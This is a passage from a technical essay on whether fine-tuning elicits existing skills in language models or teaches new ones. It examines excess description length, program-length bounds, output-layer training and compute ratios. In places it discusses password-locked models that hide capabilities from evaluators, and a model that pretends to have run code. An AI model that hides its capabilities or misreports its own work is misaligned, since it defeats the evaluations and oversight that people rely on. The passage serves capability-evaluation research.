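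This rises while the model has learned few concepts, peaks at about 1.79*K* examples, and then falls as examples become redundant. With 100 concepts, the appendix formula puts the peak at about 179 examples, when the model has seen roughly 83% of the concepts. The main text associates the transition with *K* ln *K* examples, or about 460 here, by which point the model has seen about 99%.

More importantly, the shape of this curve doesn't depend on learning separate concepts. In the toy model, the loss on new examples decays exponentially towards a floor. Any learner whose loss decays this way has the same EDL curve, even if it is gradually improving at one indivisible skill. In that case, *K* only sets how fast the loss decays.

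The point extends to other smooth learning curves. With one pass through the data, EDL per example is the average loss so far minus the current loss. That difference is close to zero at the start, grows while the loss is falling, and shrinks after the loss levels off. EDL per example therefore rises and then falls whether the model is recovering an old skill or learning a new one. The two cases differ in whether the rise is already over by the smallest training set researchers try.

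A falling curve is thus evidence of fast learning, relative to the sizes tested. But a model that picked up a simple new rule from one example would produce the same curve. The models that learned to win at tic-tac-toe by repeating the moves of a single game probably would too.

### Format as a source of bits

Even when a model has to learn a skill slowly, its EDL curve can look like elicitation at first because the model is also learning the answer format. Donoway and colleagues consider a task where the model must write "The answer is X" rather than just "X". The fixed words are easy to learn, so they add a burst of EDL in the first few examples. EDL per example then falls as the model learns the format, and may rise later as it learns to get X right.

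The researchers recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand, for example with a few solved questions in the prompt. This works well for arithmetic with short answers but is harder to apply to long chains of thought, because nobody can say exactly which tokens are format. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct learned to write "wait" and reconsider its working, the word was style, but the habit of checking may have been the skill. A score based only on the final answers would leave out most of what the model was shown in the demonstrations, while one based on every token would also count differences in wording.

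The length of the answers also affects the number of bits. The twenty competition solutions in the Nvidia experiment came to about 70,000 tokens, so even at an average loss of a tenth of a bit per token, sending them would take 7,000 bits. Much of that might be leftover uncertainty about wording, which EDL subtracts, but a long demonstration can still carry far more information than a short answer.

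### How much one label can tell a model

Donoway and colleagues argue that a single yes/no label can provide many bits, which could help explain how one such example can elicit a skill. They imagine a learner that considers *m* rules equally likely and then sees an example that only one of them fits. The learner's uncertainty about the rule falls from log₂ *m* bits to zero. With eight rules, the learner gains three bits, even though a yes/no label has an entropy of at most one bit.

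But by their own proposition, the example adds only log₂ *k* bits to EDL, where *k* is the number of possible labels, so a yes/no label adds one bit. The larger number describes how much the learner finds out about the rule, which is not what EDL measures.

The proposition's two assumptions conflict unless there are as many labels as rules. It assumes that exactly one rule predicts the observed label and that the rules divide evenly among the possible labels. If eight rules divide evenly between "yes" and "no", four fit whichever label appears, so the learner gains one bit. The learner could identify the rule from three such labels, but not from one.

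Now suppose that only one of the eight rules predicts "yes". A "yes" identifies the rule and removes three bits of uncertainty. But the learner gave "yes" a probability of one in eight, so Alice also needs three bits to send it. A "no", the much more likely label, takes about 0.2 bits to send and eliminates one rule. The average is about 0.54 bits per label. A yes/no label can therefore convey many bits when it is very surprising, and EDL can count all of them, but the average can't exceed one bit. Donoway and colleagues mistakenly state that the mutual information between label and rule can exceed the label's entropy, which is impossible because mutual information is already an average.

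A different version of their broader argument still holds. Suppose an ideal learner starts with *m* equally likely rules, one of which is always right. It needs at most log₂ *m* bits in total to receive the labels for any number of examples, or 10 bits for 1,024 rules. Once it has found the right rule, it benefits on every later question. If fine-tuning mostly selects among procedures a model already has, a few bits could therefore produce a large improvement.

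Models trained by gradient descent are not ideal learners, so this argument is only suggestive. It also leaves open where the rules came from. The 1,024 rules could include a simple one that the learner has never used, and selecting it would take no more bits than selecting a familiar one.

### Random labels, rare skills and isolated facts

If the labels are random, training on them teaches nothing that helps with new examples, so EDL should be zero. Suppose there are 1,000 questions with four equally likely labels. Alice needs two bits for each answer, or 2,000 bits in all. Encoding each new answer with the final model still takes two bits, so EDL is 2,000 − 1,000 × 2 = 0. Donoway and colleagues describe a control experiment in which randomly shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero. EDL therefore doesn't just measure how much training took place. Shuffling preserves the answers' format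 and frequencies, so the result also suggests that these contributed little to EDL in those tests.

The zero depends on the model starting out well calibrated. Tan and colleagues used random sequences of 64 tokens, which a model could encode in 704 bits each by spreading its predictions evenly over the possible tokens. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed an average of 1,068 bits because it concentrated its predictions on ordinary text. If it learned only to spread them evenly, it would need 364 fewer bits for each new sequence. Fine-tuning on random answers could therefore produce a substantial EDL without teaching the model anything we would normally call a skill.

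EDL can also be negative. If a model memorised the 1,000 random labels and became so overconfident that its loss on new questions rose to five bits, EDL would be 2,000 − 5,000, or −3,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is non-negative on average only if no training step is expected to increase the loss on new examples. This condition seems to have failed in the LIMA experiment, where the model's perplexity on held-out answers rose while the quality of its own answers improved. EDL would have fallen during that part of training.

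In another toy model, a skill matters for only a fraction *π* of the test distribution. If it lowers the loss by Δ bits on those inputs, it lowers the average loss by *π*Δ. For example, a skill that lowers the loss by 10 bits on 1% of questions lowers the average by only 0.1 bits per question. Someone looking for a rare but dangerous skill would need a test set made up of tasks that require it.

Isolated facts show even more clearly how much the choice of test matters, because EDL counts only what helps on that test. The Human Phenotype Ontology has 18,961 terms, so picking out one term's code takes about 14 bits if all are equally likely. In the experiment on medical codes, the model learned 71.9% of 800 codes, or roughly 8,000 bits. On a test of the same terms in new words, this knowledge lowers the loss and raises EDL. On a test of other terms, the codes don't help, so EDL should be close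 to zero even though the model has learned hundreds of them.

EDL can also be low for more ordinary reasons. It is zero when a model's loss stays at 2.0 bits throughout, because the model has learned nothing, and when the loss is 0.1 bits from the beginning, because the model has nothing left to learn. Researchers can distinguish these cases from elicitation by checking whether performance improved, which is why Donoway and colleagues compare EDL with the size of the improvement.

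Data can have a simple pattern and still give a low value. A strong pseudorandom generator is a short program, but its output looks random to any practical learner without the key. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that the amount of learnable information depends on the observer's computing resources. Their measure, epiplexity, is closely related to EDL. A simple heuristic for it is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, and they also give a more rigorous estimate based on the divergence between a teacher model and a student. They developed epiplexity mainly for choosing training data, and caution that it doesn't show whether what a model has learned is relevant to a particular task. Using test loss on the task of interest partly solves that problem for EDL.

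### Teaching the skill beforehand

*Bits That Count*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, covers arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In their preview of the experiments, Donoway and colleagues list models including Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B, which was trained on simple children's stories. With more data, EDL per token fell steadily when fine-tuning elicited a skill and rose at first when it taught one. In many elicitation cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance.

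The pre-teaching experiment changes what a model knows before the measurement, which avoids the circularity of sorting tasks into elicitation and teaching by how easily models learn them. In one version, the researchers first taught a model multiplication written with the usual operator, then measured EDL on a related target task. The target task had shown the teaching pattern without this preparation, but afterward it showed the elicitation pattern, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

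This is the best evidence for EDL because the researchers taught the model the prior skill themselves. Password-locked models also have a known history, but experiments on them show only how a skill returns after a model is trained to hide it. Pre-teaching lets researchers compare the same target task with and without the relevant skill, which makes it much more likely that prior ability, rather than some other feature of the task, accounts for the difference.

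But the preparation may have given the model more than multiplication, such as practice with long numbers or the habit of answering with only a number. One check would be to pre-teach the same notation with random products. If EDL on the target task still fell sharply, familiarity with the notation would explain much of the change.

The experiment shows that a model with a relevant skill needs fewer bits to learn a task, but needing few bits doesn't prove that a model already had the skill, because some new skills may be easy to learn. Even after a hundredfold reduction, say from 10,000 bits to 100, the model would still have to absorb 100 bits from the examples. The measure doesn't distinguish bits that select a procedure the model already had from bits that add to it, so the examples may still teach the model something new.

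No independent group appears to have tested the two patterns yet. Applying EDL to the harder password-locked models would be especially useful, where fine-tuning recovered little of a skill the models certainly had.

### Bits per trainable parameter

Dividing EDL by the number of trainable parameters gives a rough idea of how much each one has to absorb. Donoway and colleagues report that when this figure passes a threshold, LoRA and similar methods that train few parameters start to do noticeably worse than full fine-tuning. The threshold is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. With 100,000 trainable parameters, performance would start to suffer between about 1,000 and 10,000 bits in elicitation, but only above 100,000 bits in teaching.

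The teaching threshold makes sense as a storage limit. When Tan and colleagues trained LoRA on random sequences for a long time, it stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on their small test model. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) found that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If a task requires more than 1 bit per parameter, LoRA may well be close to capacity, especially since training for a specific task uses that capacity less efficiently than training designed to fill it.

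The elicitation threshold is harder to explain this way, because it is at least twenty times lower than the storage that Tan and colleagues measured. Part of the gap may arise because EDL leaves out information about individual training examples, which also takes up space. When Tan and colleagues planted random two-digit secrets in some training records, supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the secrets' bits and reinforcement learning stored none. When both methods reached the same accuracy at three-digit addition, reinforcement learning had stored about a third as much example-specific information as supervised fine-tuning. Models with the same level of skill can therefore hold considerably different numbers of bits in their trained parameters.

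Alternatively, the lower threshold may mostly restate the finding that elicitation has a lower EDL. Two tasks might each need at least 1,000 trainable parameters for reasons unrelated to storage. If the model absorbs 50 bits on one and 2,000 on the other, the thresholds will be 0.05 and 2 bits per parameter, though neither task has filled the available space. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports recovering up to half of a performance gap by training only 10 to 100 parameters, so the minimum number can be very small, but it needn't shrink in proportion to EDL.

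The number of bits stored per parameter also depends on where the trained parameters are placed. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tan and colleagues' LoRA weights stored 2.27 bits per parameter in the feed-forward layers and 0.53 in the attention layers, with about the same number of parameters in each case. A threshold from one LoRA set-up may therefore be wrong for another. *Bits That Count* reports that the limits reliably predict when LoRA will fall behind full fine-tuning, which makes them useful in practice, whatever the explanation. Using a threshold to classify an unfamiliar case as elicitation is riskier, because the developer would first have to show that the set-up matches the one that produced the threshold.

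### Training settings

EDL depends on the training algorithm, as Donoway and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of two runs that are identical except that one has a learning rate ten times lower. If the slower run eventually reaches the same test loss, its EDL is higher because its losses stayed high for longer on the first pass.

The 20-item example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the model can learn fast enough that its loss goes from 2.0 to 0.5 to 0.2 and then stays at 0.1, but a researcher lowers the learning rate until the loss falls by only 0.1 per item. If further passes still bring the test loss to 0.1, EDL rises from 2.4 bits to 19, even though the model had the same prior skill in both runs and ended up equally good at the task.

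Batch size also affects EDL. Training programs usually process several examples before each update, so all of the losses in a batch come from the model as it was before that update. If all 20 items are in one batch, each has a loss of about 2.0 bits on the first pass, for a total of 40 bits. EDL is then 38 bits if later passes bring the test loss down to 0.1. For the same reason, a researcher who uses batches of 32 can't see any learning within the first 32 examples, even if one of them would have been enough.

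Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable, because training procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information. They advise keeping the algorithm fixed in any comparison. This is sensible for the pre-teaching experiment, which compares versions of the same model, but less helpful for comparing different models, since a learning rate that suits one may be much too low for another. Researchers could instead tune the settings for each model and report the lowest EDL among runs that reach a chosen test loss. This would come closer to measuring what the model needs to absorb, although better settings might always turn up later.

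### Free inputs and costly mistakes

In the story of Alice and Bob, both people start with the inputs, so EDL leaves out whatever the inputs convey. Suppose a model trains on questions like "Is HP:0001337 the code for tremor?" and answers them with yes or no. If the model gives yes and no equal probability, each answer carries one bit. But each question also contains a code that would take about 14 bits to pick out from the whole catalogue. After many such questions, the model might recognise codes it had never seen before, and most of the information would have come from the questions, which EDL doesn't count.

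The choice of inputs can carry information too. LIMO selected 817 problems from tens of millions, and specifying a particular set of 817 out of ten million takes about 12,000 bits. Most of those bits probably have nothing to do with mathematics, but careful selection is supposed to help the model, and EDL does not count the information in it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, by contrast, include the compressed training data in the length of their programs.

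The loss on an answer can also be larger than the number of bits needed to pick it from the options. A model that can't tell which of four options is right gives the correct one a probability of about 1/4, for a loss of two bits. A model that is confident in a wrong option might give the correct one a probability of 1/1,000, for a loss of about ten bits. The higher loss is a reasonable measure of how far the predictions have to move, since correcting a confident error takes more information than supplying a missing answer, but it is a misleading measure of how much skill the model lacks.

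A password-locked model could easily be in this position. Without the password, it might assign the correct option a very low probability even though it can answer the question. If one example unlocks the skill, the total number of bits is still small. But if unlocking takes a few hundred examples, as with the multiple-choice tasks, losses of ten bits each could add up to more than the total for another model that learns the subject from scratch at two bits per question.

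## Measuring the shortest program that adapts a model

Excess description length measures what a model absorbs in one training run. Researchers can also measure the least information they must add to a model, by any method, for it to reach a chosen score. If a few hundred bits turn a model that fails at school mathematics into one that mostly succeeds, those bits can't hold much mathematics, so the model must already have held most of it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues have developed this idea furthest, and their results are good evidence that pretrained models hold most of what some tasks require. But their method gives only an upper bound on what a model lacks, and a short addition can still be a new skill.

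### Counting trained parameters

The simplest way to keep an addition small is to limit how many parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trains only a randomly chosen set of parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model's score and a fully fine-tuned model's, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. These counts are upper bounds on the number needed, because a better choice of parameters might do the same with fewer. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fits the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed. The curve rises smoothly, so it has no step that could mark where elicitation ends and teaching begins.

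In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adapted a model with an even smaller update. Their version of LoRA keeps a set of random directions fixed and trains only a few numbers, which set how far the weights move along each one. With 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

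Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%. Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to irrelevant detail in demonstrations that rewards don't contain. The model had the same prior skill in both cases, so the number of parameters it needs also depends on the training method.

The 15-point gain may also overstate the effect of the 13 numbers. Another table in the same paper, with baselines from a different group, gives the untrained model's score as 88.2%. Such a large difference between two tests of the same model suggests that part of the improvement came from the prompt or the answer format.

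The number of trainable dimensions a model needs also depends on the task. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a small image model needed more of them to learn CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images, than to learn CIFAR-10, which has ten.

Parameter counts are more informative when there is a control. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained random fractions of a model's LoRA parameters on examples of unwanted behaviour. One model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes pretends to have run code. Training 5% of the LoRA parameters brought out 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. The figure was zero for lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model.

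Training too few parameters taught the models nothing, and training all of them erased the difference between hidden and new behaviours. In most of the models that Kane and colleagues built for the purpose, training 3–10% separated the two most clearly, but one model needed 10–50%. These experiments concern tendencies rather than skills, since any of the models could presumably write an angry reply if asked. Even so, they suggest that a parameter count means little without a count from a similar model or behaviour to compare it with.

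### From parameters to programs

A parameter count is also hard to compare with other kinds of addition, such as training examples. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 were enough to recover much of the reasoning performance of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and that a LoRA with 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the full model was also enough. That LoRA has about ten million parameters, or roughly 150 million bits at the usual 16 bits each. If the 29 solutions averaged 5,000 tokens and the model needed one bit per token to encode them, they would take about 145,000 bits, about a thousandth as many.

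Vergara-Browne and colleagues put such additions on one scale by treating each as a computer program. They define a task by a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs, and a program's score is its average over those inputs. The complexity of a task *T* at a target score *δ* is then

*C*(*T*, *δ*) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least *δ* on *T*

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems on its own would probably be very long, because it would have to understand English as well as do the sums. It could be much shorter if it could consult a language model. The conditional complexity, *C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*), is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can read the model's weights, *θ*, for free. The difference between the two is the information the model holds about the task:

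*I*(*T*, *δ*; *θ*) = *C*(*T*, *δ*) − *C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*)

Suppose the shortest stand-alone program for a task were a billion bits long, and the shortest one with access to the model were 5,000. The model would then hold all but 5,000 of the billion bits. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that many tasks require a long program on their own but only a short one given the pretrained weights.

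No algorithm can compute these lengths in general. But any program that reaches the target is at least as long as the shortest one, so researchers can look for short programs and report the best they find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds:

- A prompt program contains a few solved examples, sometimes with instructions, and puts them before each question.
- A data program contains training examples. When it runs, it decompresses a batch, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decompress the next.
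- An adapter program contains the trained LoRA weights and adds them to the model.

They compress prompts and training examples using the model's own predictions, so text to which the model assigns high probability takes few bits. A data program resembles Alice's message to Bob, except that it must include the questions as well as the answers, and they don't subtract the leftover uncertainty.

The target is a score rather than a loss, which can change the conclusion. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, versions of the Qwen model with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters also reached a lower loss on held-out solutions after fine-tuning, but their reasoning scores barely improved or got worse. Judged by loss, they could appear to have learned something useful, but a program that fine-tuned them this way would still miss the target score.

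### What a few thousand bits can do

The experiments used SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion). On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with reference translations.

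Most of those bits are probably computer code. The Python script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits, or 463 characters. If both of these are prompt programs, as their lengths suggest, the compressed prompts take only about 650 and 290 bits. That is too short to teach a model arithmetic or French, and the models' weights did not change. This is stronger evidence of elicitation than URIAL's chat scores, because GSM8K has checkable answers. The prompt may have done little more than show the model what form of answer to give, in which case the low starting scores understate what it could already do.

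Raising Olmo3-32B's score further, from 72.2% to 78.4%, took a program of 1.2 million bits, about 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%. For Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, prompts did best among the shortest programs, data programs at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable rules such as "do not use commas", all three models needed slightly more than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) to reach their best scores.

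A control with random weights shows how much performance depended on pretraining. The best program for an untrained copy of Olmo3-7B scored 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model. Even the training set's 395,000 examples were not enough to teach the skill to an untrained network. But the control doesn't show whether pretraining supplied the mathematics or only the knowledge of language that a model needs to learn mathematics from examples. On IFEval, the untrained copy scored 26.6%, perhaps because meaningless text can also satisfy instructions such as avoiding commas.

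### The same tasks after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measured post-trained models. Post-training raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. It had a larger effect on program length. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed 5 million bits to reach its best score in mathematics and 25 million to reach its best in instruction following. After post-training, extending programs beyond about 10,000 bits made very little difference to scores.

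They interpret this as post-training bringing out what the model learned in pretraining. The shorter programs can't establish that, because the program would also shrink if post-training had taught the model an entirely new skill. Post-training puts information into the weights, which the program can use without adding to its own length. Codex, for example, would need only a short program to write Python after training on 100 billion tokens of code.

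The results for the pretrained models give an upper bound on how much post-training had to add, but only for scores those models could reach. Olmo3-7B can reach 67.6% in mathematics with 5 million extra bits, so post-training had to add at most that much to achieve that score. The results give no such bound for SmolLM3's improvement from 58.4% to 82.8%, because no program got the pretrained model to 82.8%.

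The drop in length may also have two more ordinary causes. First, the developers' post-training data included training material for both GSM8K and IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could partly explain it. They therefore drew the same curves for translation and for e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but the figures they cite for the drop come from GSM8K and IFEval. Second, their pretrained models appear to come from the end of the first pretraining stage. SmolLM3 was trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens between that stage and post-training, 40% as many as in the first stage, and some of the improvement may be due to those tokens.

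### The output layer as a boundary

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) define "superficial" by where a change takes place rather than by its size. They call knowledge superficial if a language model can acquire it by adjusting only its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They consider this superficial because the earlier layers, which relate tokens to one another, stay unchanged.

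To measure it, they took Llama-2 base models, froze everything except the output layer, and trained that layer to match the next-token probabilities of Meta's chat versions.

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| With new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6% | 23% | 80% |
| With new output layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0% |
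| Llama-2-13B-chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0% |

Across the two model sizes, the new output layer recovered 58% of the chat models' gain in mathematics and 78% of their gain on TruthfulQA, which tests for answers that are both true and informative. The new layer also did better than LIMA's data or URIAL's prompt on nearly all of these measures. Chen, Perin and colleagues conclude that much of alignment is superficial, but that reasoning and the use of context need deeper changes.

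In their example, a problem about the cost of pastries, the base model added three prices without multiplying them by the quantities. With the new output layer, it correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330 but gave the total as $894, while the chat model got the right answer, $694. The researchers attribute the error to a lack of arithmetic ability, which changing the output layer can't provide.

The example also shows that the output layer affects more than style. Each word a model generates becomes part of its input, so opening with "To find the total cost" instead of a heading changes what the frozen layers compute next. That probably explains how a layer that can't do arithmetic nearly quadrupled the 7-billion-parameter model's score. In another experiment, the researchers extracted a simple linear adjustment from the smaller chat model and applied it to the larger base model, whose mathematics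 score rose from 6.6% to 16.8%. Such an adjustment seems unlikely to contain a method for solving word problems, so most of this gain looks like elicitation.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the output layer is a poor place to look for short programs. When they applied the method to Olmo3-7B, it produced neither short programs nor high scores. The layer is large. In Llama-2-7B it has about 131 million weights, or roughly 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. They also see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a linear layer can reach it.

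The reply refutes the claim that fine-tuning for reasoning must add a lot. Morris and colleagues got most of their improvement in mathematics from 26 bytes, although these adjusted layers throughout the network. But Chen, Perin and colleagues asked which part of the computation has to change, and program length doesn't show that, because a tiny addition can still alter how a model relates one token to another.

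### A program as long as the model

The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best score on GSM8K only with the longest program in the study, which was about 5×10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. This result is part of the evidence for the paper's claim that pretrained models may need gigabytes of added information to perform at their best. However, the program's length is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest program that would reach that score, and such a bound can be very loose.

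The figure is almost exactly the size of SmolLM3, whose 3×10⁹ parameters take 4.8×10¹⁰ bits at 16 bits each. The program that reached the plateau apparently contained a complete set of fine-tuned weights, so its length reflects how the researchers stored the result rather than how much the model had to learn.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the same argument against someone else's estimate. BitDelta, a compression method, stores the difference between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version at about one bit per parameter, with little loss of performance. Its developers take this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. For SmolLM3, one bit per parameter would be 3×10⁹ bits, yet the whole GSM8K training set takes only 3×10⁷, and a program could contain the data and repeat the training. (The paper says that BitDelta's result understates the information fine-tuning adds,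 but these numbers imply that it overstates it.)

By that reasoning, SmolLM3's best score should need no more than about 3×10⁷ bits plus a short script, which is 1,600 times less than 5×10¹⁰. The researchers trained on the full dataset as a data program, so it is odd that this shorter program didn't match the longer one. The learning rate may explain this. They tried 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ for data programs but 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ for full sets of weights, so if 10⁻⁶ worked best, no data program repeated that run. The estimates of a few megabytes or less for Olmo3-7B are a better guide to what a pretrained model lacks.

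Other bounds may be loose too. Ordinary zip compression would have cut the size of stored weights by about a fifth, but the researchers left it out because it was slow. They also tried combining a few training batches with a few trained weights, but this did not produce shorter programs. The existing programs may already be close to the shortest possible, or this particular combination may simply not work.

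The choice of programming language matters more for short programs. The study treats Python and all its libraries as part of the machine, so the code that loads, runs and trains a model doesn't count toward the program's length. By a mathematical theorem, switching to another machine changes every task's complexity by at most a fixed amount. But that amount could easily exceed 4,358 bits, since a program for a machine without the libraries would have to include them. The difference in length between two programs on the same machine is therefore more meaningful than the length of either.

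### Short additions that are new

A safe's six-digit combination is one of the awkward cases for the Codex definition, but program length handles it quite well. A program that states the combination needs about 20 bits whether or not it can read the model's weights, so the model holds no information about the combination. The superficial alignment hypothesis, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate it, doesn't cover this case because it concerns only tasks that would be complex without the model.

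Most tasks, however, combine things the model already knows with things it doesn't. Suppose a test sets school mathematics in an invented notation whose rules fit on one page. A stand-alone program that solves the test would be very long, while one with access to the model would need little more than the page. The measure correctly indicates that the model already has nearly everything the task requires, but the model must still be taught the rules of the notation.

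Program length, like excess description length, counts bits the same way whether they select a procedure the model already has or supply a new one, so no cutoff in bits could separate elicitation from teaching.

The information a model holds about a task is a better quantity for this purpose, since it compares the length of the shortest program that does the task with the model to the length of the shortest one that does it without any pretrained model. But nobody knows how to estimate it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the shortest program without a pretrained model is hard to find, and upper bounds on the two lengths would not bound the difference between them.

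They nevertheless suggest using this quantity to judge the release of a model's weights, arguing that releasing a model doesn't make a dangerous task easier if the model holds little information about it. But a model can't hold more information about a task than the task's complexity. A dangerous procedure that fits on a page of 3,000 characters takes at most 24,000 bits, so by this measure no model could hold much information about it. A model that recited the page on request would still make the task much easier for people who didn't know the procedure.

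### The cost of finding the program

The definition measures the length of a program but not the work of finding it. Suppose a password-locked model's password is ten random letters. Adding it to a prompt takes about 47 bits, so a very short program can unlock the skill, but an evaluator who had to guess the password would face about 140 trillion possibilities.

Evaluators who don't know the password can only report the shortest program they have found. For the harder locked models in Le and colleagues' study, which fine-tuning mostly failed to unlock, they might find only a very long program or none. They would then conclude that the models lacked the skill, although the password, which is only a few dozen bits long, would have unlocked it.

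Finding the 13 numbers that improved Qwen's mathematics also took a lot of computation. Morris and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems for three passes, with four attempts at each problem, for a total of 90,000 attempted solutions, each checked against a correct answer. They repeated this procedure for seven learning rates and three random seeds. The result fits in 26 bytes, but anyone without those bytes would have to run the search to get the same improvement.

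## Comparing fine-tuning compute with pretraining compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, includes the work of finding the program, which program length leaves out. A simple test based on compute is to count a gain as elicited if fine-tuning used only a tiny fraction of the compute used in pretraining. The reasoning is that teaching a new skill should take a noticeable share of the pretraining compute.

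The ratio of fine-tuning compute to pretraining compute is easy to calculate and useful for estimating the resources a modification requires. But it is a weak test of elicitation, because compute depends on how much a model trained, not on how much of the material was new to it.

### From operations to tokens

To process one token, a standard language model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each of them. Training therefore costs about six operations per parameter per token:

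*C* ≈ 6 · *P* · *D*

Here *C* is the compute in FLOP (floating-point operations), *P* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens, counting repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer developers this formula as one way to estimate their training compute. When someone fine-tunes all the weights of a model, *P* is the same in both stages and 6*P* cancels:

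fine-tuning compute / pretraining compute ≈ (fine-tuning tokens × epochs) / pretraining tokens

LoRA is somewhat cheaper than this suggests, since it skips most of the work of calculating changes to the frozen weights.

LIMA, the chat assistant fine-tuned on a thousand demonstrations, trained on 750,000 tokens for 15 epochs, or 11.25 million tokens in total. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports 1.4 trillion pretraining tokens for the base model, so fine-tuning used 0.0008% as many, or about one part in 124,000. Pretraining took about 21 days on 2,048 processors. At the same speed, those processors would complete LIMA's 15 epochs in under 15 seconds. The released version came from between the fifth and tenth epochs, so its ratio is even lower.

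One would expect a ratio this small from elicitation, but the contents of the pretraining data are better evidence for it. About 2% of the tokens, or 28 billion, came from Stack Exchange, and Touvron and colleagues sorted the answers from highest score to lowest. The base model had therefore trained on a huge number of questions followed by well-rated answers before fine-tuning on LIMA's 400 examples from the same network of sites.

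### Minerva and phi-1

Longer runs are harder to classify. Google made Minerva, a set of models for mathematics and science, by continuing to train three sizes of PaLM, a general language model, on scientific papers and web pages containing formulas (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*). PaLM's pretraining used 780 billion tokens (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*).

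| Model size | Further training tokens | Ratio to pretraining | MATH (competition problems) | GSM8K (school problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 164 billion | 21% | 1.5% to 14.1% | 4.1% to 16.2% |
| 62 billion | 109 billion | 14% | 4.4% to 27.6% | 33.0% to 52.4% |
| 540 billion | 26 billion | 3.3% | 8.8% to 33.6% | 56.5% to 58.8% |

The largest model had the smallest ratio and the biggest gain on MATH. But its further training used about ten times as much compute as the smallest model's, because a larger model uses more compute per token. The ratio also depends on how it is measured. Davidson and colleagues compared hours of processor time instead of tokens and got about 10% for the largest model. Minerva's much smaller training batches probably used the hardware less efficiently than PaLM's, which would explain part of the difference.

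The papers and mathematical web pages were not in PaLM's pretraining data, and Lewkowycz and colleagues took care to keep the formulas that ordinary methods of cleaning web text often strip out. The models therefore had plenty of new material to learn from, even though a ratio of 3.3% might suggest elicitation.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative than the ratio. The researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter PaLM directly on MATH's training problems, using about 790 million tokens, or 0.1% of its pretraining. Its score rose from 1.5% to at most 5.6%, compared with 14.1% for the Minerva model of the same size. The same fine-tuning didn't help Minerva, whose score fell to about 13%. If PaLM had already had most of the skill, fine-tuning on these problems should have elicited more of it. I lean towards thinking that Minerva's training taught the skill, though human-written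 solutions have elicited little in other experiments too.

phi-1, a small Microsoft model for writing Python, is a more mixed case. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, pretrained it on about 50 billion tokens of filtered code and synthetic textbooks, counting repeats. They then fine-tuned it on roughly 880,000 short exercises with solutions. The fine-tuning ran for 6,000 steps of 256 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long:

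6,000 × 256 × 2,048 ≈ 3.1 billion tokens

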